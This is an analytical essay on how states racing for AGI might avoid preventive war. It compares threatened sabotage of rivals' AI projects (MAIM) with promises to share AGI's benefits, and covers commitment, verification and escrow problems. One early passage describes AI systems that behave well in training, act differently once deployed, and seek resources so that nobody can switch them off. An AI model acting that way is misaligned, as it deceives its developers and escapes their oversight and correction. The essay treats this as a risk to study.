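# Promised Benefits or Threatened Sabotage: Two Ways to Keep Peace Among States Seeking AGI

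## Why a state might attack a rival's AGI project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do essentially all the economically useful cognitive work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several American companies say openly that they are trying to build such systems, and some Chinese developers share the ambition. Scholars of international relations have begun to ask what a government would do if it believed a rival was about to build one first. It might try to catch up or negotiate, or it might attack the rival's project before it succeeds, by hacking it or bombing its data centres.

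Nobody knows when AGI will arrive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have shortened quickly since then. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it already exists.

When a rival builds AGI may matter less to a government than how fast AI improves afterward. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Suppose one AI can do first-rate AI research at 100 times human pace, and its owner runs 10,000 copies. Even if this speeds up progress only tenfold, a decade of development fits into a year. A lead of a few months could then grow into one that no rival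 can close.

In the extreme case, a state could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on every rival. This would be very hard to achieve against nuclear powers, because the state would have to escape nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might make that possible through, for example, sensors that reveal submarines, systems that find every mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike.

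The political scientist James Fearon doubts all of this in his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). To disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, an attacker has to destroy its submarines, launchers and hidden warheads all at once, in an operation that nobody can rehearse. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons randomly, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country in advance. Fearon's example is North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with its enemies' but whose nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also think it unclear whether a decisive advantage is possible.

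That is a good reason to doubt the advantage, but a weaker reason to think states won't fear it. Governments act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller points out in the same RAND collection, so a leader who wrongly thinks a rival is close to a disarming strike has the same motive to act as one who is right. There is also no way to settle the matter in advance. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people guessing whether a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

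### Two different fears

A rival's AGI project can threaten a state in two ways. The rival might succeed and keep control of its AI, leaving everyone else at its mercy, or it might lose control and cause a disaster for everyone, including itself. Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on the observation that either outcome endangers a state's survival.

Domination is the more familiar fear. In its worst form, which Patell and Guest call "trampling", the leading state uses its advantage to end another country's existence as an independent power. The danger depends heavily on what the leading state's current government wants and on what its next one will want.

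Even a perfectly benevolent government can lose control of its AI. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding the behaviour they like, but many different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour. A system may therefore behave well in training and then act quite differently once it is deployed. Whatever its goals, it will usually achieve more of them if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 per cent of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

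Competition makes this second danger worse. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton decided that the chance of the bomb igniting the atmosphere must be no higher than three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of ten per cent or more rather than fall behind. Other countries would bear that risk without any say in it.

The two fears call for different remedies. If a state fears domination, a believable promise of a share in the benefits might calm it. That promise doesn't help if the project's makers cannot control their AI, because they could not deliver the promised share. But loss of control is a danger to rivals as well. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, notes in the RAND collection that neither the United States nor China has any interest in the other losing control of its systems, and he sees room for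 shared safety standards. In theory, a threat to disable the project addresses both fears, because an AI that is no longer running can't be used to dominate other states or escape its makers' control.

### Striking early, and reasons not to

A preventive attack is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as opposed to answering an attack. The logic is that of a closing window. A state that expects to be far weaker in two years than it is today may prefer a dangerous fight now to helplessness later, even if the rival has done nothing hostile yet. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme for this kind of reason. Some years earlier Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, had proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. (Neither attack took place, which is worth remembering.)

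*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, RAND, 2025) works through three scenarios and judges the probability of war over AGI to be low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state seems more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This complicates the usual picture, in which the state that is behind attacks the leader. Promising the state that is behind a share of the benefits would not restrain a leader that wants to keep its monopoly.

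Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a lagging state would attack. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks may not stop a large programme. Both front-runners have nuclear weapons, which makes it hard to imagine either going to war over something as outwardly harmless as training software. But Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they expect the temptation to attack to grow if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. Taiwan adds to the danger, because its factories produce a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use.

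Much of this disagreement is about how fast AI will advance. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many uneven steps, over a longer period than enthusiasts suppose. If so, states would not face a single moment when they must attack or submit. This is much less reassuring if an intelligence recursion can compress a decade of progress into a year. Mazarr thinks neither Washington nor Beijing currently sees such a moment approaching, though a clear threshold on the path to superintelligence could change their minds.

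### Deterrence, assurance, commitment and verification

Deterrence means discouraging an action by threatening a response that would make it not worth taking. During the Cold War, each superpower kept enough protected nuclear weapons to destroy the other even after being hit first, so neither had anything to gain by starting a nuclear war. In sabotage deterrence, a state similarly discourages a rival from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to disable the rival's AI project.

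Assurance, by contrast, means convincing a rival that it won't be harmed if it holds back. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their own missile defences. This left each open to retaliation, which gave the other some reason to believe that it would not strike first.

Assurance faces the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot bind itself now. For example, an inventor who gives a large manufacturer the only copy of a design in return for a share of future sales has nothing left to withhold if the manufacturer doesn't pay. A court might help the inventor, but no court could force a superpower to keep its promise. AGI makes the problem unusually severe. Patell and Guest observe that a penalty that looks enormous today may look trivial to a country that AI has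 made vastly richer, and that a government's intentions may change as overwhelming power comes within reach.

States use verification to confirm that others are keeping an agreement. Under the Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, governments let one another fly unarmed aircraft over their territory to check for threatening deployments. AI is harder to inspect. Observers can count missiles from the air, but progress in AI is largely in code, data and private computer clusters, as Kreps points out. Large data centres are visible, but observers can tell little from the outside about what the machines inside are doing.

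### Two ways to keep the peace

Some proposals rely on benefit-sharing assurance, a promise made before AGI exists that a rival will receive a share of the benefits of AGI. The share could be money, access to AI services or a say in how the technology develops. The promise is meant to make waiting more attractive than attacking. Mueller, who calls this approach ["reassure and reward"](#), compares the danger to Japan's position in 1941, when leaders who expected only decline chose a disastrous war.

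Mueller thinks such rewards work best when they continue for as long as the recipient behaves well, and when neither side gains much by leaving the arrangement.

The other approach is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a version of sabotage deterrence. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. Under MAIM, a state that seeks sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project, with methods that range from quiet tampering to missile strikes. If every government knows this, none has much reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in roughly this position, because data centres are easy to damage and very hard to protect.

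It is odd to prevent preventive attacks by threatening them. Nuclear deterrence relied on the threat to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat to act first. Mazarr objects that this reverses the logic of the Cold War. Defenders of MAIM can answer that a threat everyone believes never has to be carried out, but the strength of that answer depends on how well states can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary AI development.

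### What stability would require

An arrangement counts as stable here if no state launches a preventive attack, no state races recklessly, and the arrangement lasts through the arrival of AGI.

Preventive attack includes covert sabotage as well as bombing. Small attacks can lead to large ones, particularly when the victim is unsure who attacked or what will come next. A supporter of MAIM might still find this definition too strict, since a spoiled training run is a much smaller failure than a missile strike, and some covert interference could be part of a working balance.

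A race is reckless when states give up safety to stay ahead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models mathematically how this can happen even to competitors who understand the danger. In the model, the winner takes nearly everything, so waiting has little value. Under some conditions, each competitor deploys as fast as it can even though it expects to lose by doing so. Two states could end up in such a race even if they avoided attacking each other for years.

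An arrangement must also last, which is easy to overlook. A promise may hold while the parties are roughly equal and collapse once one of them no longer needs the other. Threats can also stop working, for instance if a rival learns to train powerful AI on hardware that nobody can find. In the same model, verification slows the race during development but adds instability at the end, when a competitor might break out. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff they describe to last for decades, but think it gives states time to work out better ways of checking on each other.

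One question in the debate over these approaches is whether they can be combined. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) recommends international cooperation, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists benefit sharing among the measures that might help states move from mutual threats of sabotage to a verified agreement. But the measures can also conflict. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicion while making it better able to attack, and a state that hardens its data centres against sabotage gives up the vulnerability that might have reassured others.

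Either approach could also fail because states misread each other. Under MAIM, a government might mistake a commercial training run for a bid for dominance and attack it; Mazarr warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". With promises, a rival may mistake a sincere offer for a trick to buy time, or trust an insincere one until it is too late to respond.

The evidence on both questions comes from formal models, the history of nuclear programmes, laboratory experiments and crisis simulations, public opinion, and current dealings between the United States and China. These kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so each has to be examined separately. None of it comes from a case in which a government believed that a rival was about to gain decisive power from AGI and had to choose what to do.

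## Deterrence by threatened sabotage

MAIM is one part of a strategy that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose for the United States. The other parts are nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities out of the wrong hands, and competitiveness, which means not letting anyone else reach superintelligence first. Mazarr calls MAIM the linchpin of the strategy. Competitiveness fits a little awkwardly with MAIM, because a government working hard to stay ahead in AI may look a lot like one making the bid for dominance that rivals threaten to punish under MAIM.

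### The argument and the ladder

The argument starts from the two fears described above, that a state building superintelligence will dominate everyone else or will lose control of it. Promises of good behaviour would not reassure that state's rivals. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, argues that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. (Taken strictly, this would rule out promises to share benefits too, although the original MAIM paper ends by calling for negotiations over shared benefits.) But rivals can sabotage the project while it is under way, and they can be expected to do so.

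Those means form an escalation ladder, a sequence of responses from mild to severe. Espionage comes first, because a state has to know what its rival is building. Next is covert sabotage, which degrades a project without revealing that anyone has attacked it. Above that are overt cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI. A state would normally start low and escalate only if the rival carried on, so the rival gets several chances to back down before a physical strike.

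Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM is already the default. They base this partly on the ordinary work of intelligence agencies, which, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, without needing a theory of superintelligence. So the capability probably exists, but that doesn't show that it deters anyone. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks why the world does not already see threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, beyond export controls. A supporter could answer that no project has yet come close enough to provoke them. In that case MAIM is a prediction about how governments will behave in a future crisis, and "already" overstates how much of it is true now.

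The case that large data centres cannot be shielded is stronger. Training the best models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI companies have lax security and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money from its AI programme, and a rival that didn't fix them would gain on it. Protection is therefore possible but slow and expensive, and a state with a comfortable lead might decide to pay for it.

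### Keeping the standoff stable

Unless states maintain this deterrence, the same facts could lead to a series of panicky attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend several measures, most of which make AI projects easier to watch or less dangerous to attack.

States would declare their escalation ladders in advance, saying which activities they would respond to and roughly how, so that a rival would not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people. They would also refrain from hardening those data centres against attack, because a state that leaves its AI project exposed gives its rivals some reason to think they can wait before attacking. Treaty limits on missile defence follow the same logic.

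Inspections would let states distinguish a data centre used in a bid for dominance from one that only runs a popular chatbot. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections of data centres and methods for confirming where chips are. The most ambitious measure is a joint off-switch, which would let any of several states shut down AI infrastructure they share. A government alarmed by activity on that infrastructure could then stop it without attacking anyone. It could also stop it out of spite or to gain an advantage in an unrelated dispute, so the participants would need rules about when to use the switch.

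Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal version of MAIM needs no new treaties, while more stable versions include verification and enforcement. They expect the minimal version to develop into the more stable ones. Wary states are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt if they can neither detect nor stop a violation, and the threat of sabotage gives them a reason to want inspections and a way to press for them.

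Abecassis thinks this is circular. A state that threatens to attack if a rival crosses some line must be able to tell when that happens, which requires the inspections the threat was supposed to secure. Without them, he suggests, the state might have to threaten targets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, which is close to blackmail. Espionage may partly solve the problem, since rough intelligence could support a rough threat, but only if AI companies remain easy to spy on. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), observe that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Security weak enough to let a foreign government monitor a project also leaves the model open to theft by others, which is hard to reconcile with the nonproliferation part of the strategy.

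### Acting first instead of retaliating

Nuclear deterrence makes a first strike cost more than it could gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* expresses this in a formula. Let V be the value of a successful first strike, I the cost of launching it, D the damage from retaliation, and π the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used. A state is indifferent between striking and waiting when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0. It therefore strikes only if V is greater than

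V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I = 1 and D = 100, a strike with an even chance of disarming the enemy is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 102. With a one in ten chance, the threshold is 910, and it keeps rising as the chance, π, falls toward zero. In this model, submarines keep the peace by keeping π very small.

In the paper's model of an AGI race, the size of a possible disaster, D, gives a state no reason to hold back, however large it is. Waiting does nothing to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, because the state's rival may cause one anyway. MAIM can be read as an attempt to restore a cost that falls on the state that races, but it does this by acting before the danger arrives. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, not with retaliation for a nuclear attack.

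Wildeford and Delaney, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, think nuclear deterrence works because of features that MAIM mostly lacks. Everyone can see a nuclear attack coming and knows who launched it. The victim's weapons will very likely survive and reach their targets. The weapons don't launch automatically, and both sides understand all this beforehand. In AI, by contrast, a government might not know who had attacked its project, and nobody knows whether a counterattack would work.

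Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this applies the wrong standard. MAIM doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike, because a state disrupts a threatening project whenever it sees one instead of waiting to be attacked. It also doesn't need attribution, because a developer who expects sabotage has a reason not to start, no matter who would carry it out.

The reply seems right about retaliation. It is less convincing about attribution, because Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use early attacks, on the lower rungs of the ladder, to warn a rival that it has crossed a line if all other communication fails. Covert sabotage is a poor way to send that warning. The victim may blame bad engineering, and even if it suspects an attack, it may not know whose demands to meet. The reply also does not resolve two other items on Wildeford and Delaney's list, since a threat to act first still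 has to work and the other side still has to believe it.

A threat of sabotage may also be hard to believe because the state making it may itself be deterred by the threat of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American policy as evidence that vague threats can deter. But if the policy deters cyberattacks on important infrastructure, it should also deter the cyberattacks on American data centres that MAIM depends on.

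### Would the threat change a government's mind?

Soon after the MAIM paper appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raised a problem that doesn't depend on any comparison with nuclear weapons. A government loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, it may as well continue and hope the attack never comes.

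Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, and that a sabotaged project leaves it 5 worse off than if it had stopped voluntarily. The state then does better by continuing unless sabotage has more than about a 95% chance of success. If the attackers would also do 100 worth of damage elsewhere, that threshold falls to about 49%. These numbers are invented and leave out the danger of losing control of the AI, but they show why the threat has to be either nearly certain to work or much broader than an attack on one AI project.

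Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion using a standard distinction. Deterrence by denial persuades a rival that its plan will fail, while deterrence by punishment persuades it that even success would leave it worse off. MAIM relies mainly on denial, and Abecassis doubts that sabotage can deny much, because developers can restart from an earlier saved version of a model. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotage and slow each other's projects, but he has yet to see one halted. Delay may be a weak deterrent when the prize is world dominance. To strengthen deterrence, a state would have to threaten punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

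How much sabotage could achieve depends on what it has to destroy. Mazarr, restating the RAND objections in 2026, says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind the few enormous sites and fragile supply chains that a frontier project needs at a given time. Both views could be right, since a handful of attacks might stop one training run and the industry around it might then start another. Mazarr also thinks that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could simply prevent the attack.

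Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a government that refuses to be deterred. Mounting sabotage would show that government how seriously others took the matter and force it to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. The government might also choose a safer route to advanced AI if rivals reserved their worst threats for the riskiest one. If it hardened its data centres and refused to talk, everyone else would have good evidence of its intentions. They also don't believe that any state would in fact press on at all costs once it expected such a response.

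Much of this answer defends a more modest claim than the original. Slowing a rival and learning about its intentions are worthwhile, but they are different from deterring it. The last part does defend deterrence, and Abecassis gives it some support by granting that cautious leaders may decline a very expensive gamble even when the expected value favours it. He also thinks that fear of a rival could make leaders unusually willing to gamble, and nobody knows which is more likely.

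Rehman and colleagues also object that threatening sabotage is unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the aggressive act and that stopping it is self-defence. This is a fair answer if a bid for dominance is really under way, but a much weaker one if the attacker has misjudged an ordinary commercial project. Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor intelligence and early attacks are dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is partly true, but a declared policy of attacking first could make governments more willing to act on poor intelligence.

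### Small leads and red lines

Some of the disagreement is about whether any state will have a lead worth attacking. In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States and noted that it could narrow the gap by stealing models. If no state gets far ahead, states have little reason to sabotage each other. One defender of MAIM, commenting beneath their article, agreed that the gap between states matters more than the absolute level of their AI, and suggested that stealing a rival's model could count as a mild form of attack because it narrows the gap.

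Hendrycks and Khoja argue mainly that an intelligence recursion could make a small lead enormous before the other side caught up. They therefore use a recursion as their leading example of a red line, a threshold that would provoke sabotage if a rival crossed it.

Abecassis objects that this red line may come too late and is unclear. A recursion might finish before anyone could detect it and respond. Companies also automate their research a little at a time, so a government could move toward a full recursion without taking any step that seemed to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, is also difficult. A model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too, and even developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do.

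Hendrycks and Khoja say that under most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. If the projections are wrong, states could use the same inspections to enforce earlier red lines. They also say a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a severe enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how severe, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Laws that require people to behave "reasonably" are also vague, and most people obey them.

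The power grid is an imperfect comparison. Bringing it down would be a sudden and drastic act with no innocent explanation, and a government can avoid it without giving up anything it values. Better AI, by contrast, brings in money every day, so companies have a constant reason to move a little closer to any vague limit. They have already moved some way toward it. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the world is arguably seeing the early stages of a recursion, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents, AI systems that write and test software by themselves. No government appears to have treated that as a reason to attack, which is consistent with the line being either hard to see or clear but still some distance away.

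Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that poor visibility makes every version of the problem worse. Abecassis prefers to draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Abecassis's institute, made a similar proposal in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules. An earlier line gives everyone more time to react, but it would delay many of the benefits of advanced AI, and a government might find it harder to justify bombing a data centre that had not yet been used for anything dangerous.

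### Putting numbers on the chain

Oscar Delaney later reviewed the debate alone in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025) and estimated how likely MAIM is to describe the world accurately. For simplicity, Delaney assumes that the United States is ahead and that China would do the sabotaging. The argument then needs three premises.

| Premise | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
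| China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| Given that, China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months | about 60% |
| Given both, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying 0.7 by 0.6 by 0.6 gives 0.252, or about 25%.

Delaney describes the premises as "largely independent", which is slightly confusing. If each probability is conditional on the earlier premises, multiplying them is correct whether or not the premises are independent. Independence matters only if one of the probabilities is not conditional in this way. It could then matter a good deal, because Delaney also notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

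Suppose there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down if attacked, and that China can partly tell whether it would. China attacks in 80% of the cases where the United States would back down and in 30% of those where it wouldn't. China still attacks 60% of the time overall, but the probability that it attacks and the United States backs down is 0.6 times 0.8, or 48%, compared with 36% if the two were independent. Multiplying by the 70% for the first premise gives about 34% instead of 25%. China's judgement could also be worse than chance, which would push the result below 25%.

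Adding ten percentage points to the probability of every premise raises the estimate to 39%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 15%. Nobody has data that could settle differences of ten points, so the estimate is best used to find out where people disagree.

The 25% also leaves out the outcome MAIM's supporters would like best, in which the United States never races because it expects an attack. Delaney's second premise holds only if China attacks and causes a delay, so it would be false in this case even though the threat had worked. Delaney discusses this possibility and refers to threats as well as actions in the conclusion, but doesn't include it in the calculation.

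On Delaney's figures, the remaining 75% includes a 30% chance that China never expects to be disempowered, a 28% chance that it does but fails to mount an effective attack, and about a 17% chance that it mounts one but the United States refuses to back down. In that last case, the United States might retreat into hardened facilities and keep going, or the two countries might go to war. Effective sabotage would therefore lead to American restraint in about three cases out of five. Someone could accept all these estimates and still think MAIM is far too dangerous to encourage.

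Delaney says that whether to encourage deterrence by threatened sabotage is a separate question. The answer depends on judgements that no forecast can supply. If nuclear war would be the worst outcome, avoiding escalation comes first. If superintelligence built in a hurry would almost certainly escape control, forcing a slowdown may be worth some risk of war. People also differ over how bad it would be for China, or for the United States, to shape the long-term future alone.

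### Hardening as an alternative

The main rebuttals from 2026 recommend the opposite of MAIM's advice on hardening. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Because neither would fully trust such a promise, the United States would also watch foreign AI closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and disperse, conceal and defend its own AI infrastructure. Mazarr wants to restore what he regards as the real source of nuclear peace, the knowledge that no attacker could strike with impunity. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours a more resilient AI industry, and new ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Its strategy doesn't try to win the race or slow it down.

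A government cannot easily follow both kinds of advice. Under MAIM, burying or dispersing data centres is a warning sign, and Hendrycks and Khoja would treat it as evidence of bad intentions if the government also refused to talk. Under the RAND proposals, a cautious government would bury or disperse its data centres to discourage an attack. A rival watching the construction from outside could not tell which advice the government was following.

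Delaney shows that the choice between MAIM and an American race leads to very different policies. Someone who prefers MAIM should want remote data centres and less than the highest level of cybersecurity. Someone who prefers the race should want hardened sites, training spread over many places, a promise of severe retaliation for sabotage, and commitments that persuade China that the United States won't use its lead to crush it. Research on verification is useful to both.

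The better advice depends largely on how fast AI improves. If progress is as gradual and uneven as Mazarr expects, a well-protected AI industry makes an attack pointless and gives no one sudden control over everyone else. But if recursive AI improvement can turn a small lead into a decisive one within months, the same protection would shield a state's bid for dominance until rivals could no longer stop it.

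## What can be promised to a rival, and why it might be believed

Under MAIM, the states that are behind threaten the leader. With benefit-sharing assurance, the leader offers them a share of the benefits, so that they have less to fear from its success. The main obstacle is the commitment problem, because most of the benefits would arrive only after AGI had been built.

### What a share would change

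A promised share of AGI's benefits makes losing the race less bad. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that a state that has been credibly promised a share may do better by cutting its own AI spending and collecting the benefits than by entering a risky winner-takes-all race.

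The same reasoning applies to an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values its future at 10 if a rival builds AGI and shares nothing, at 60 if the rival shares, and at 30 if it attacks the project now. It attacks if the rival promises nothing, but waits if the rival promises to share and it sees more than a 40% chance that the rival will keep its word. If war would be so destructive that attacking is worth only 15, anything above a 10% chance is enough. A promise therefore doesn't have to be very believable if the alternative is bad enough.

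The leader can also use a share of the benefits to encourage restraint, perhaps by offering it only to states that adopt certain safety standards, stop the most dangerous research or refrain from stealing models. It must then be able to check whether they have complied and withhold the benefits if they haven't. Such offers can also backfire. Governments that expect the United States to reward them for slowing down may speed up first so that they can demand more in return.

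Finally, a share of the benefits can give the recipient something to lose. If a country's hospitals run on the leader's AI, or its budget depends on a percentage of the leader's AI profits, it would hurt itself by destroying the leader's data centres. This works only if the benefits keep coming. A lump sum makes losing the race less painful, but once the money has arrived, the recipient can attack without losing it.

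### What there is to share

Dennis and colleagues divide the benefits that could be promised into development resources, access to AI systems and financial proceeds. They write mostly about poorer countries, but the options look rather different when the recipient is a rival.

Development resources include computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods, all of which a rival needs to compete. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing technology could narrow the gap enough to draw a state into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

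Access is easier to control. A leader could let a rival use its models over the internet without handing over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It could offer only narrow systems, such as those for medicine or logistics, or general systems at least a generation behind its best. It could also monitor how the rival used them and cut off access at any time, though this control would worry the rival. A leader cannot take back a model's weights once it has released them, so sharing weights is a more reliable way to provide benefits but also more dangerous.

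Money is the most flexible option, since the recipient can spend it on anything, including AI. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a sizeable fraction of world output. The promise costs little while such profits are hypothetical. OpenAI began with a similar arrangement, which capped investors' returns and directed anything above the cap to a nonprofit. By early 2025 it was planning to move away from the cap to attract investors, according to press reports cited by Dennis and colleagues. Rival governments might also buy shares in an AGI company. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* suggests up to perhaps 20% for any one country.

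None of this deals directly with the fear of domination. To address that, a leader might offer protection in a war, technology that is useful mainly for defence, or a promise not to build certain offensive systems. It might also give other governments a say in decisions, for example by letting them add their own tests for new models or consulting them before deploying one. Even sharing defensive technology requires care, because a better missile defence could upset the nuclear balance.

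### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Benefit sharing, in the narrow sense, leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged. Power sharing shifts that balance, for example by handing over the weights of the best models, supplying offensive weapons, or granting a veto over the development of new systems. The line between the two is blurry, since a large enough irrevocable gift of money can buy a great deal of power.

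Benefits may satisfy a state that keeps its own AI programme, but probably not one that has to give it up. Suppose the United States asks China to stop developing frontier AI in return for cheap access to American models. If China agrees and the Americans later cut it off, it will have given up its best means of responding and may have lost years of progress. A copy of the weights would remain useful whatever Washington decided. A veto would be worth less than the weights unless a technical mechanism enforced it.

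Power sharing is dangerous for the leader because the recipient could use its new power to race or attack. The leader would therefore prefer to offer benefits it can revoke, but these give a suspicious rival the least security.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a compromise in which the state that is behind forgoes one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries. The pact can be self-enforcing, meaning each side does better by keeping to it than by leaving. But when the rewards of being first are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

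### Making the promise believable

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to destroy them. In their model, an aggressive government keeps such a promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. Spending money in advance to show good faith proves little, because an aggressive government would spend it too if that gave it enough time. A promise of benefits needs much the same kind of penalty behind it, since a state that can dominate its rivals can also stop providing the benefits.

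A good track record helps while the leader still needs other countries, and the leader could start building one now by reliably sharing modest benefits. Rich countries' record so far is not encouraging. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 members of the OECD, a club of mostly wealthy states, exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. A leader with a decisive advantage could ignore most of the damage to its reputation abroad, and its voters might not punish it for breaking a promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest think reputation would still matter somewhat, because a government may prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt that this is enough.

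A treaty would be hard for China to enforce once the United States had become stronger. Domestic law is more promising because Congress would keep its authority over the president, so a law requiring its consent to a first strike might still bind. But presidents have often found ways around such limits. The Trump administration held that it needed no congressional approval to bomb Iran's nuclear programme in 2025. One proposed law would have covered only combat operations that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike could be over much sooner.

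Phased agreements require less trust at the start. For example, China might halt part of its AI programme without dismantling it, and restart if American benefits stopped arriving. This protects China only as long as it could still catch up after restarting. If an intelligence recursion had already put the United States far ahead, the option to restart would be nearly useless. It would therefore make sense for the recipient to insist on getting the benefits that are hardest to take back, such as power stations, before the leader pulls away.

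Outside verification has a similar time limit. Inspectors can reveal a breach, but others have to punish it, so inspections are most useful while rivals can still respond. Inspectors would also have to check both that known AI systems lack dangerous abilities and that no secret systems exist. The second check might require tracking most of the large computers in the country. Checking whether promised benefits have arrived is simpler, at least for money. But a recipient may not know whether it is getting the leader's best model, or whether a promise of military protection is real until it needs that protection.

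Escrow, in which an independent third party holds assets that the leader forfeits if it breaks its promise, comes closer to binding a dominant state. Patell and Guest see three difficulties:

- If the leader gets its assets back on a fixed date, it can simply wait until then. Their suggested solution is to keep AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control and let Americans use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if Washington broke its word.
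- Growth could make the deposit trivial, like any other penalty. The leader could add to it as its economy grows, or deposit something that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.
- A dominant leader might take its assets back by force. The host could destroy them at the first sign of an attack on anyone, so the leader would have to strike its victim and the host at the same time.

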